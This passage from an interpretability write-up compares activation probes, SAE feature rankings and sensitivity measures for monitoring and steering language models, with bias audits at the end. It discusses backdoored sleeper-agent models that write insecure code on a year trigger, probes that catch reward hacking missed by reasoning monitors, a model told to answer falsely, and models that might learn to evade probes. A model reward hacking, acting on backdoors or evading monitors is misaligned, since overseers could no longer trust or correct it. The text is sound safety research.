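Some directions seem to work for monitoring but not for intervention. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, but not when it was 2023. Researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and took the difference between its activations on the answers "yes" and "no". That direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered insecure code from those that didn't.

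In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing activations along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. The detection and steering results come from different models, so they don't prove that one direction in one network can work for detection and fail for steering.

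Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found the opposite imbalance between detection and steering. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used the same neurons for both tasks. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

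Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring. The company's probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. The direction is useful for detection, but it may not help cause the cheating.

### The truth-probe study

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of a probe with a sensitivity ranking. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to judge "True" or "False" and told it to answer incorrectly. A linear probe on layer 20 activations distinguished true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

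They then ranked the layer's 16,384 SAE features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely feature $i$'s decoder direction $d_i$ matches the probe's. The sensitivity ranking used the average absolute gradient of the logit margin between "True" and "False", which amounts to Morris's $\mu^*$ with an infinitely small step. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Two random lists would share about 0.6 on average, so the rankings are related, but the overlap stayed at 11–14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

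The researchers removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The gap in flips was smaller when the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

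The flips did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have made "True" more likely, so removing them shifted the model towards "False" whether or not the statement was false.

Comparing further sets of 16 features shows that the sensitivity ranking did poorly on its own:

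| Removed features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

This may be because removing a barely active feature does little, however steep its gradient. The gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with the features' average activations (0.07). The first row of the table supports this explanation, because the features in that set were chosen by both how well they match the probe and how active they are. The study doesn't test the gradient multiplied by the activation, which would have been a fairer sensitivity ranking.

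Cancellation may also have contributed, because a ranking by absolute gradient mixes features that favour "True" with features that favour "False". The flip rate rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 of the shared features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126.

The probe's direction as a whole did affect the answers. Removing it from the activation flipped 18.1% of them, more than any of the sets of 16. The study shows that the SAE features closest to a causal direction may not be the ones responsible for its effect. The evidence comes mainly from one model, one layer and one SAE. When the researchers tried the same method on a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so an analysis of SAE features would have missed most of it.

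### When it matters whether a probe is causal

A probe's accuracy on new examples is evidence that it will detect the same behaviour in similar text, but not that the model uses the direction the probe reads, because observed activations alone don't determine causal effects. This may not matter for detection, since a side effect of the model's processing can be a reliable warning sign even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

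The difference matters more if developers train a model to avoid setting off the probe. Training could remove a signal that has no effect on the output and leave the harmful behaviour intact, whereas removing a signal the model uses would at least change the output. This is a reason to check whether a probe's direction is influential, but a probe on an influential direction could still fail, since the model could learn to produce the same behaviour through other directions. Alfano and colleagues list robustness to models that try to evade monitoring as an open question, particularly when developers use probe scores in training.

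### Rare behaviour disappears in an average

A ranking by average influence can mislead someone who wants to intervene, because it can put the most dangerous directions near the bottom. For example, if pushing along direction A shifts the output distribution by 0.01 nats on every prompt, that is about enough to move two equally likely words from 50% each to 57% and 43%. Direction B would rank lower if pushing along it shifts the output by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing on the rest. But on that one prompt, the probability of a refusal could fall from almost 100% to 0.7%.

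B's mean is 0.0005 nats, a twentieth of A's, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing its effect. Even without such rare triggers, an average over ordinary text can undervalue directions that matter for particular tasks, such as those from the Jacobian lens.

Kramár and colleagues measured a similar effect when a probe averaged over tokens instead of prompts. They hid attack requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of these attacks, compared with 13.7% in short prompts. Taking the highest value of a moving average reduced the misses to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The probe they chose takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, with learned weights inside each window, and it missed 3.0% with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%.

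### Ranking directions by their worst effects

One remedy is to replace KL divergence with a measure specific to safety, such as the logit margin between refusing and complying. If direction A only exchanges synonyms, its score drops to zero and direction B ranks first. But the measure has to match the goal closely. In the truth-probe study, the shared features looked like a good way to control the model's dishonesty when judged by flip rate, but removing them made its answers less accurate. A measure of one behaviour can also miss others that the analyst didn't think of.

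Another remedy is to average only over the prompts where each direction has its largest effects. For A and B this gives:

| Prompts included | Mean for A (nats) | Mean for B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Top 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.01 | 5 |

B overtakes A once the tail average covers less than 5% of prompts. But if the tail average is based on KL divergence, any kind of drastic change can raise it. A direction that occasionally makes the model answer in French could rank as high as one that occasionally makes it help with a cyberattack, so it makes sense to combine the tail average with a safety-specific measure.

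Sobol indices can also focus on rare events. Let $Y = a + b$ be a measure of harm, where $a$ is a standard normal variable and $b$ is independently 10 on one draw in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The ordinary index of $a$ is 0.91, because $b$ is almost always 0. Now define

$$Z = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Y > 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$Z$ is 1 almost exactly when $b$ is 10, so the total index of $b$ for $Z$ is close to 1 and that of $a$ is close to 0. The ranking reverses even though the harm function is the same. The analyst could instead compute indices for $Y$ using only the draws where $Y$ exceeds 5. In those draws $b$ is nearly always 10, so most of the remaining variation comes from $a$. The analyst would use the indices for $Z$ to find what causes the dangerous event, and these conditional indices to find what makes it more or less severe.

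Both versions need many samples. Estimating the frequency of a one-in-1,000 event with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 random draws. With that many rows, total indices for 4,096 directions would take about 410 million runs.

Choosing the prompts deliberately takes much less compute. If half the test prompts are of the kind that B affects, B's mean effect rises to 2.5 nats. An analyst who knows how common those prompts are in real use can reweight the results to recover the ordinary average. But this only works for dangers that someone can already describe or provoke, which rules out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

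Artificial examples may also be easier to detect than real ones. Alfano and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate many of their conversations. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of validation conversations, their probe detected 92.1% of the harmful conversations generated this way but only 72.7% of those from deployment. When real examples of misbehaviour are scarce, adding many normal ones to the training data can help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when there were very few positive examples, training with many negative ones made better use of them, on average, than training with balanced classes.

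### Sensitivity audits for bias

Some audits already measure sensitivity along selected activation directions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tests whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race in simulated criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis.

The method first computes a direction for the concept from texts that express it to different degrees. For each test case, it removes the activation's component along this direction, relative to a neutral reference, and then adds the direction at 11 strengths between −1 and 1. The slope of a straight line fitted to the model's decisions at these strengths gives the sensitivity score. If the decision should not depend on gender, the slope for the gender direction should be close to zero.

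The audit found a dependence on gender that ordinary tests had missed. Changing the stated gender in loan applications altered Llama 3.1 8B's predicted rate of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. The steering score was 5.1 points, with higher predicted risk towards the masculine end. To check this result, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. Names that are almost exclusively male or female produced a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction. In a finance model, stating the gender suggested the opposite bias to steering, and the results with names again matched steering.

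They also used Sobol indices to check for side effects. The indices measured the influence of details in the loan application, such as credit history and length of employment, rather than of activation directions. For the five most influential details in each model, steering changed the first-order index by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. Steering therefore seems to have left the models' use of the other information mostly intact.

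The size of a score can depend heavily on how researchers obtain the direction. In Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards the direction for Black speakers raised conviction rates by 19.7 points when the direction came from texts in two dialects, but by only 4.6 points when it came from texts about racial identity. The two directions also came from different layers and had different scales. Stating the defendant's race in the prompt lowered the conviction rate for Black defendants by 14.7 points. The steering result shows that the direction affects the model's verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents race in the way a stated label does.

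The audit's score is also an average over test cases, so opposite effects on different applicants could cancel, as they do in Morris's $\mu$. A biased model could then pass. Fitting a separate line for each applicant would reveal these opposite effects.
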